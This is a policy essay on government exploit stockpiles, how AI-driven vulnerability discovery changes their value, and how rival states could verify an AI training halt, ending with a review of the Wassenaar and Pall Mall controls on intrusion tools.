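In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. In June, NotPetya used EternalBlue and other methods to spread from Ukraine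 around the world, and did damage that the White House put at $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

Both attacks came after the patch, so they exploited an N-day, and organisations that had updated were largely safe from this route. It is fair to blame slow patching for much of the damage, but because the NSA had kept the flaw secret for years, organisations had only two months to patch when they could have had five years. Most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, and a fix issued in 2012 would probably have reached nearly all of those machines long before the theft.

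Public demand for openness after the leak, described in Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using, disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017), helped produce the charter. None of its criteria directly covers how well the agency can protect the exploit itself. Besides the danger of theft, every use of an exploit risks revealing it to the target. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the leak, and thought the group had probably captured them from an NSA attack.

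### How long a secret lasts

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on whether somebody else will find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that a private research group let RAND examine. They estimated that the exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits the group had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average.

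*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two parties had separately reported the same flaw, using more than 2,600 records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures are from the October 2017 version; the first version, in July, had higher rates for the browsers because it counted some automatic duplicates as rediscoveries.

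RAND studied exploits from specialists who wanted to keep them, whereas Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported for repair. People seeking rewards and people working for spy agencies may search different code by different methods, which would keep the overlap in what they find low. Neither study could observe the case that matters most to a government, in which an adversary finds the same flaw and also keeps quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this is the case critics of secrecy worry about. The Shadow Brokers leak provides a little evidence, since others had already found one of five serious flaws in it, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on so small a sample.

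Even then, an exploit seller gave Motherboard a shorter estimate, with an average nearer one year and a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

Small differences in the yearly rediscovery rate compound. If others find 5.7% of a stockpile each year, an exploit has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. At 12.7% the chance is 51%, and at 50% it is 3%.

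### What cheap discovery does to a stockpile

All of these estimates predate AI systems that search for flaws, and undisclosed flaws now seem to stay secret for less time. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026, and half of those that AI found let an attacker run code remotely (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Those are the flaws that spies most want to keep secret. Reported flaws will also have shorter lives, since some disclosure policies will soon give software makers only 30 days to patch them (Shepherd, 2026, *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

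AI also removes one of the likely reasons for RAND's low figure, since spies and software makers who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws.

But the service can find replacements more cheaply too. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the exploits cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. They used known Linux flaws and gave full control only to someone already on the machine, so they are not comparable to the browser exploits a broker once offered up to $3 million for. But they do show how little it now costs to turn a flaw into an exploit, which took skilled people a median of 22 days for each of the RAND exploits.

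A service that wants a constant stock must replace each exploit as it expires:

replacements per year = size of stock ÷ average life in years

The table applies this to a stock of 60 exploits. The numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Average life | Cost of each exploit | Replacements a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 years | $1 million | 10 | $10 million |
| Shorter life, same cost | 1 year | $1 million | 60 | $60 million |
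| Shorter life, cheap replacements | 1 year | $100,000 | 60 | $6 million |
| Very short life, flaws growing scarce | 3 months | $500,000 | 240 | $120 million |

In the third case the service is better off than before, although each exploit lasts a sixth as long. In the fourth, defenders have found so many flaws that keeping a stock becomes very expensive. Which case comes true depends on whether serious flaws in well-audited software run out, which is still unsettled.

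Either way, each flaw becomes less worth keeping, because the service can use it for less time and an enemy is more likely to find it and use it against the service's own country. Healey and Daniel argue that the US process must change to handle the coming increase in flaws. Its board meets monthly and allows a week or two for objections, a schedule designed for far fewer flaws.

A service with a strong model could look for an exploit when it needed one instead of storing exploits for years, so its lasting asset would be the model. Governments would then find it easier to accept disclosing flaws and harder to accept a training halt. Pre-positioning is a partial exception, because a military plan needs access that will still work on an unknown date, and a service can hardly rely on finding a new flaw in a power station's equipment when a war starts.

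### Signs of demand in 2026

The plainest evidence is OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. According to this summary, the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies in early 2026 about automated reconnaissance of the power grids, utilities and sensitive networks of China and other adversaries. The aim was to find targets and software flaws to use in a future conflict. The report relied on unnamed people who knew of the plans, and it described talks rather than a working system.

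On 2 March, Beijing protested against a US plan to partner with AI firms. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States had carried out attacks and pre-positioning against Chinese infrastructure even before AI, and accused Washington of making technology companies serve its military aims (Zhao (2026), in *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). China promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect itself, but did not propose that both sides give up such tools.

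The US government has also sought early access to the most capable models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would provide this access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) considers the result a licensing system in practice, partly because of that month's export-control order against Anthropic. Early access has a safety purpose, but it would also give an intelligence agency up to a month to search for flaws before defenders elsewhere had the same model. No public evidence shows that an agency has used it this way, but *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

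If companies send unpatched flaws to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, the government will have those flaws too, which is what American critics dislike about China's rule. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that Gold Eagle's promises were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

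China's demand is easier to see in its purchasing. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, for uses of AI that include cyber operations. The requests don't establish that the military already has these capabilities. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, judges that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive operations, and adds that a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to assist intelligence work, so a company there has no legal basis for refusing. In November, suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to find and exploit a zero-day in medical-imaging software and took full control of a university server (The Hacker News, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software*, 2026).

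Other governments depend on models they do not control. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models cut off government users in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A halt would restrict the two leaders more than these states, which were not going to train frontier models anyway, but it might entrench their dependence.

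### The bargaining problem

Suppose two states must each decide whether to halt training. Each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is State A's ranking and the second is State B's.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B halts, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 2, even though both would get 3 if they halted together.

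Real states deal with each other repeatedly, which makes a halt easier to sustain. Suppose the two agree to halt indefinitely, the numbers are monthly benefits, and each state values each month 5% less than the one before. A state that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices, and 2 a month afterwards, when both are training again. With these numbers, cheating leaves a state better off only if it stays hidden for 14 months or more. A halt therefore doesn't need instant detection, but each side does need some way to check on the other.

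The 4 in the corner is also questionable, because it assumes that a state gains by being the only one with better hacking models. If others copy the lead within half a year, or if thieves take the model, being alone might be worth only 2. Then halting is A's best reply to a rival that halts, and A should halt whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. The obstacle becomes a lack of mutual trust instead of a conflict of interests. Governments that disagree about a halt may do so because they estimate this payoff differently.

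### Should security services be exempt?

One way to gain governments' support would be to bind companies but exempt intelligence and military services. States often keep control of such matters themselves, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Supporters of an exemption can argue that a treaty without one would get no signatures, that the services already hack under legal supervision, and that they need good tools to track terrorists and hostile spies.

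Much depends on what the exemption permits. Even without one, services could keep using existing models during a training halt and improve the software around them. They would keep most of their current capabilities, including the ability to look for flaws on demand.

An exemption for training new models would be far more damaging. Cyber skill grows with general coding skill, so an exempt training run would produce a model that was better at almost everything, and the state that ran it would gain an advantage in science and business as well as hacking. The leading US models come from private companies, so an exempt project would probably use the same engineers and chips as a commercial one. A company could keep training under a government contract, and a rival state would see a halt that exempted the most important developers.

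The other objection is that an agency may fail to keep the capability secure. The NSA had strong reasons to protect its hacking tools but still lost them, including EternalBlue. Losing a model could be worse because it can go on finding new flaws, while an exploit loses much of its value as people install the patch.

The exemptions in the US equities process suggest how such a clause might develop. The government disclosed that the exemptions exist but classified their details. An ally might accept that secrecy, but a rival would be foolish to accept it when asked to stop its own training.

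A narrower exemption might let services adapt existing models for defined tasks, using little computing power and starting from weights that both sides had already declared. This would still allow them some advantage, because post-training has recently been a large source of progress. But it would allow less than a general exemption, while restricting the services less than a complete ban would.

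### Why states might still agree

Governments have their own reasons to fear these models, the first of which is crime. The Five Eyes agencies warned in June that AI is lowering barriers for malicious actors (Digital Watch). Crime and poorly controlled cyberweapons both spread across geopolitical divides. WannaCry, which North Korea built using a tool developed by American spies, hit Russia's interior ministry and Chinese universities.

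Proliferation also weakens the case for racing. Open-weight models are only six or seven months behind in cyber, so everyone soon has the capability that a leading state paid to develop. Foreign spies may get it even sooner by using that state's commercial models, as the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude, an American product. Access restrictions reduce this problem but did not prevent that campaign.

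A state's own exposure to attack may be the most persuasive reason, because officials can now measure it. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British departments found more than 400 flaws in their systems during tests with frontier models. By December the number had reached 1,300 across 18 departments, according to *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (The i Paper, 2026). A government that sees such a list may worry more about what a rival's next model will find, but it may equally conclude that it needs a better model to finish the repairs.

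Intelligence services with large stockpiles of older, hand-made exploits might even gain from a halt, because those exploits would work for longer if defenders' tools stopped improving. The advantage would be limited, since existing models already find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. It would also appeal more to the NSA than to a service that was counting on AI to help it catch up.

AI agents could also raise the risk of accidental war. To the victim, mapping a power grid for espionage looks much like preparing to switch it off. If AI agents on both sides continuously searched each other's infrastructure, a government in a crisis could mistake routine reconnaissance for the start of an attack. Washington and Beijing have already accused each other of preparing such attacks, and both would be safer with fewer alarms. A training halt would not remove the agents they already have,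 but it would stop those agents from becoming more capable while the two governments worked out what was off limits.

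## How rival states could check the trigger and the halt

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, each would want to check for itself whether a model had reached the trigger and whether training had then stopped. Training has outward signs because it uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but a model's hacking ability can't be observed until somebody tests the model or uses it in an attack.

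### Why cyber results are hard to share

The most convincing evidence that a model has reached the zero-day level is an exploit that works on current software, but anyone who receives the exploit can also use it. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into. Under a treaty, it would have had to ask China to accept its best evidence without seeing it, or give Chinese spies a way into millions of machines. Waiting for a patch before sharing the exploit would only partly solve this.

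A government may also classify what it learns. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, the US testing institute, CAISI, was to receive unreleased models regularly, some with their safeguards weakened or removed. An institute with such access might learn that a model had crossed the trigger threshold before anyone else outside the developer did. But its government's security services might want to use the model, and publishing the result would reveal to rivals what those services could now do. Participants in The Future Society's London session expected governments and companies to cite national security to get around red lines.

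A developer that wants to stay below the trigger can test its model with poor tools and little computing power. A security service can avoid testing altogether by never declaring its model. Even commercial developers keep strong models private for months. In December 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model on the company's own index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

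### Sealed answers, joint tests and hidden exploits

Two rival states could build a shared set of tests with sealed answers. Each would plant flaws in copies of real programs and record where they were. It would then run these answers through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse, and publish the fingerprint. After the test, it would reveal the answers, and anyone could recompute the fingerprint to check that they hadn't changed. A rival could guess a short answer, such as a line number, by hashing every possibility, so each state would add a long random string to its answers before hashing them.

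Sealing shows that the marking was fair, but not that the developer submitted its best model or tried hard to pass. The tests would also have to use planted flaws, because no state would contribute a zero-day it wanted to keep. Success would therefore be weaker evidence that a model can exploit hardened software than the expert tests of Astra were.

Participants in the London session wanted developers to make similar cryptographic commitments about their training runs and their models' capabilities. A company could not secretly change its account afterward, but the original account could still be false.

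Joint testing guards better against half-hearted testing, because the rival's experts can choose some of the prompts, tools and budget. The British and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but their countries are allies and the model came from a Chinese company. American and Chinese testers would examine each other's models, and each side would worry that the visitors were learning how to build or steal them.

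A state could also prove that it has an exploit without handing it over. Its model could break into a machine that the rival supplies and return a random value, much as in CatastropheBench. But the rival could record the attack and keep the exploit, so a neutral party would have to run the machine and wipe it afterwards. A zero-knowledge proof needs no such machine. It shows mathematically that the state knows an input that makes a program malfunction, without revealing that input. Researchers have produced such proofs for known flaws in real programs, but a complete browser attack would be much harder to prove this way. Neither method shows that a model found the flaw without human help.

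### Assessors inside the laboratory

Someone who works inside the laboratory can see how a result came about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it could not publish all the relevant information itself because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, including the details of computing power and training that a treaty partner would want.

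METR's first month at Anthropic showed how redactions can limit an outside check. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but a rival government reading the assessment would still get METR's verdict without most of the reasons for it.

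On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm.

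METR's part of the programme is the most relevant to a halt because it will sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and nobody is assigned to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Many safety researchers also thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

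Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared resident assessors to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The last objection matters most for a treaty, because China could hardly rely on an American non-profit that an American company could dismiss. The companies' pledge to use outside auditors is part of a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). A treaty would need to guarantee the assessors' access and let each side choose some of them.

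| Arrangement | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests with sealed answers | The marking was fair | The developer used its best model and tried hard |
| Joint testing | What a declared model did under agreed conditions | No stronger model exists elsewhere |
| Result without the exploit | Someone has a working exploit | A model found it unaided |
| Resident assessors | What happened in the parts of the laboratory they could see | Anything about a secret site, or the details the host redacts |

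All four work better for proving that a model has reached the trigger than for proving that a country has no such model.

### Checking that training has stopped

The most detailed treaty draft, by Scher and colleagues, relies on counting the operations, or individual calculations, used in training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks.

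Governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and short-notice inspections. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring.

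A rough calculation of what inspectors would be looking for assumes that each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that a cheat wants to finish a training run in 90 days.

| Size of training run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 3 | About $90,000 |
| 10^24 operations | About 260 | About $8 million |
| 10^26 operations | About 26,000 | About $800 million |

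Sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so one permitted group is not much of a danger. A state that linked 16 such groups, or about 260 chips, could reach that total in three months, though splitting a run between sites makes it slower and harder to manage. It is much harder to hide 26,000 chips than 260.

Inspectors must also work out what the chips they have found are doing. A halt would let companies keep serving customers, so monitoring has to distinguish training a model from using it. This is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the training run producing answers, as it does for customers. OpenAI's August pause affected this kind of training.

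Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose record-keeping for a slowdown that could also help verify a halt. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the output fed back into training. It would sort the jobs by whether they improved capabilities and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from those it classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that the company publish how it allocates computing power and let outsiders verify the figures.

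Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. It could rent chips elsewhere or mislabel its research. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days. The method is therefore better suited to verifying a slowdown than a complete halt.

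Watching only the leading laboratories would leave large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total, so inspectors would also need records from cloud companies and other large owners of computing hardware.

Some proposals would give the signatories keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop training by withholding its key. Finke assumes that governments will not have this power and will comply mainly to protect their reputations. States have accepted intrusive checks before, including inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Finke attributes this to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

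### Computing power as a stand-in for hacking ability

Using computing power for the trigger as well as the halt would make the trigger easier to check, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see hacking ability. But such a trigger could miss models that advance the frontier. Anthropic said on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A trigger set at 10^26 operations, the threshold California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses to define a frontier model, would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

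In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). Those models may well have been bigger, but better methods evidently let the company advance without exceeding 10^26 FLOP very often.

The statement covers only "most" models, so it does not show that the best hacking models took little computing power to train. A reply to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Mythos and Fable could be among the exceptions. The post argues that the figure, which includes reinforcement learning, is bad news for treaties based on monitoring computing power, since dangerous training may soon fit on unmonitored clusters. That worry is justified for a limit of 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues propose a limit a hundred times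 lower, which would still stop a run just under 10^26. But if the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will fit under 10^24 in about four years. For this reason, their draft also restricts research and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, though a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

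OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss doesn't capture what the later training adds. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model.

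Cyber ability is particularly hard to predict from any measure of training. Opus 5, for example, nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Cyber ability also depends heavily on how people use the model after training. Astra could split its browser attack among many copies of itself, and none of that work counted as training. Measuring computing power is useful for checking whether large training runs have stopped, but only tests can show whether a model has reached the trigger.

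### From a suspected crossing to a confirmed halt

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to halt training when any model can break into three of ten fully patched programs without human help. A joint technical body runs the checks. In this example, the model suspected of reaching that threshold belongs to an American company. All the dates are invented.

| Day | Step | Who reveals what | Where it could stall |
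|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A resident assessor sees the model break into a current browser | The assessor tells the joint body which model it was, but not how the attack works | The company demands redactions, or Washington classifies the result |
| 2 | The company pauses that training run | It publishes fingerprints of the exploit and the model's weights, and reports the flaw to the browser's maker | A US agency wants to keep the flaw secret for its own use |
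| 5–20 | Both countries test the model on ten programs | The company lets their testers use it under supervision | The two sides argue about tools and computing budget |
| 21 | The joint body declares a crossing unless the tests have ruled it out | The testers report how many programs the model broke into | If the declaration needs a vote, either country can block it |
| 22–30 | Both governments order a halt | Developers and cloud companies list their chips, sites and current training runs | Either government leaves out a military site |
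| 31–60 | Inspectors check the sites | Operators show their logs, electricity records and chips | A site refuses entry, or disguises training as customer use |
| 61 | The joint body confirms that training has stopped at the declared sites | Inspectors publish the number of sites and any unresolved problems | The two sides disagree about what a gap in the logs means |

Once users have installed the patch, the company can reveal the exploit, and China can check it against the fingerprint from day 2. The fingerprint of the weights stops the company from substituting a weaker model for the joint test, but only if the company sealed the right model, which the assessor has to confirm.

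Without the pause on day 2, the model could keep improving during the almost three weeks that the tests and the vote take. But a rival could use these pauses to disrupt training by raising one false suspicion after another. To limit this, the treaty could require evidence from an assessor and end each provisional pause after a month unless the joint body extended it.

The case is much harder if the suspected model belongs to a Chinese or American security service. No assessor would be present on day 0. The first evidence might be an intercepted message or an unusual attack, and the accusing government would have to either reveal how it knew or ask its rival to admit inspectors without offering proof. A right to inspect a set number of sites each year without giving a reason would avoid that choice, but both militaries would dislike it.

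Inspections can discourage cheating even if they miss some of it. In the earlier example of two states that value each month 5% less than the one before, cheating is no longer worthwhile if inspectors have more than about a 5% chance of discovering it each month. But 260 chips would finish a secret training run of 10^24 operations in only three months, and inspectors with a 5% chance of discovery each month would catch about one such run in seven before it finished.

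## Earlier attempts to limit intrusion tools

Governments have already tried to restrict hacking tools through agreements that lack the inspectors a training halt would need. The Wassenaar Arrangement regulates exports of these tools, and the Pall Mall Process sets voluntary rules for the companies that sell them and the governments that buy them, but neither stops anyone from building them.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

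The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and nearly all European Union states. Members keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and require exporters to get a licence for anything listed. They change the lists by consensus, but each member writes the changes into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. At least 22 other states apply the dual-use list, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

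According to Korzak's *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (2025), the control on intrusion software followed the Arab Spring, when it emerged that spyware from Western companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team had aided human rights abuses. In 2013 the members defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective countermeasures, in order to extract or change data or take control of the device. The control covers the systems that generate, deliver or remotely direct intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought this difference between what the text defined and what it controlled was one reason so many people misunderstood it.

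Security researchers had good reason to be alarmed, because the definition describes a technique rather than a purpose. Most exploits defeat some protective countermeasure, including those that researchers write to convince a software maker that a flaw is real. Penetration testers use tools that generate exploits, deliver them and direct the machines they break into. Someone might therefore have needed an export licence to explain a new exploit to a foreign company so that it could fix the flaw. Researchers wanted to protect exchanges like the Log4j report, which went from China to an American foundation, although China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that the control implicitly extended to vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

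In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put the control into American law. Companies, academics and members of Congress warned that the rule could harm security research and incident response, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*. The government abandoned the draft within the year and went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

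By 2017 the members had agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) and cyber incident response. SIPRI notes that the exemptions do not explicitly cover penetration-testing tools or exploits, and that some governments appear to require licences for advanced forms of both. The table shows how the changes would probably affect five hypothetical exports.

| What a company or researcher sends abroad | Licence under the 2013 text? | Licence after 2017? |
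|---|---|---|
| A spyware control system, to a police force | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of a new exploit, to the software's maker | Arguably | No, this is vulnerability disclosure |
| The same explanation, to an exploit broker | Arguably | Arguably |
| Details of an attack in progress, to the victim's foreign office | Arguably | No, this is incident response |
| A tool that generates exploits, to a bank testing its own network | Arguably | Depends on the licensing authority |

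The United States adopted the amended control in October 2021, eight years after agreeing to the original. The rule lets companies export most of these items to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits for some government customers. This licence exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The owner's consent distinguishes a penetration tester from a spy better than any description of their code, but the test depends on how much the exporter knows about the customer.

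### What the export control achieved

The control has blocked some sales. European Union governments refused 13 licences for intrusion-software systems in 2017 and granted 16. Between 2015 and 2022, the number granted or applied for never exceeded 25 a year. SIPRI warns that these figures are hard to interpret because nobody outside the licensing offices knows which products they cover. For 2022, only 14 member states reported any data on surveillance exports.

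Abuse also continued inside the EU. In 2023, a European Parliament inquiry found that several member states had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, in violation of EU law. The export control could not have prevented all such abuse, because companies do not need a licence to send such tools between member states.

SIPRI found 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, with 58% of the makers in India, Israel and Italy. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but voluntarily applies its dual-use list. Korzak describes Israel's rules on intrusion software as less strict than the 2013 Wassenaar text and adds that companies can avoid licensing by moving their offices.

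A company can also leave the software on its own computers and let foreign customers use it over the internet. Governments have not settled how export controls apply in that case. The same question arose with the June 2026 order against Anthropic, in which the US government treated access to a running model as something it could control.

In 2021 the European Union tried to solve the wording problem by considering harm as well as technical features. Companies must now seek a licence for unlisted surveillance technology that meets a harm-based definition (Human Rights Watch 2026). This definition better describes what the rule is meant to prevent. But by September 2025 SIPRI knew of no case in which a government had told an exporter to apply under this clause, or an exporter had come forward. A harm-based rule requires somebody to notice the likely harm and be willing to report it, and the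 company best placed to notice loses a sale if it reports.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London on 6 February 2024. It covers the whole commercial market for hacking, including spyware, exploit brokers and hackers for hire. Twenty-five states and 14 industry organisations took part, including Google and Microsoft. The founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), accepts that these tools have legitimate uses. It also avoids Wassenaar's early mistake by leaving payments for defensive research, and for security tests that the system's owner has agreed to, out of its working definitions.

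A code of practice for states followed at a conference in Paris in April 2025. Representatives of 45 states and international organisations attended, and 25 states backed the code at first, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). Nine states from the London launch, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, were not among those 25. The number of states backing the code has since risen to 27.

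*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) asks governments to consider the risk of repression when they license exports, and to arrange independent oversight of their own use of commercial tools. It also asks them to have a process for deciding what to do with the security flaws they discover, as the United States already does. Many of the other provisions only ask governments to explore opportunities, for example to exclude irresponsible companies from public contracts or to discourage former government hackers from misusing their skills. The code is voluntary and non-binding.

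The Pall Mall code also leaves states free to do most of what they did before. They may lawfully use commercial hacking tools for national security, defence, serious criminal investigations and cybersecurity. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) points out that the process does not cover tools that governments build themselves. The United States could therefore support the code without giving up any of the NSA's own exploits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has explained why governments want to keep this market, calling the tools "an essential part of many countries' toolkits" against serious crime and threats to national security (*Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*, Infosecurity Magazine).

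Governments adopted the guidelines for industry on 11 November 2026, after Britain and France received 68 responses to a public consultation, 27 of them from companies. Under the guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the text, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan (Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply will have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

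*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that civil society groups had asked for the guidelines to go further and mandate technical kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a tool after selling it. Governments will next discuss how to carry out both texts. There is still no proper mechanism for reporting what each country has done.

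Israel and India, which together have 16 of the 43 spyware makers that SIPRI found, have not joined the code. Spain has not joined either, which one analyst called striking. China and Russia were not among the code's first supporters.

### Signs of changed behaviour

*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, reports little evidence that any country that signed the code has changed how it handles hacking tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure are still present in seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany.

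The finding comes from a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, not from the Tech Accord's own research. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia*, the study also found that 21 of the 31 largest makers of commercial spying tools operate outside international rules. The study projects that the market will grow from about $55 billion in 2025 to $168.7 billion in 2033.

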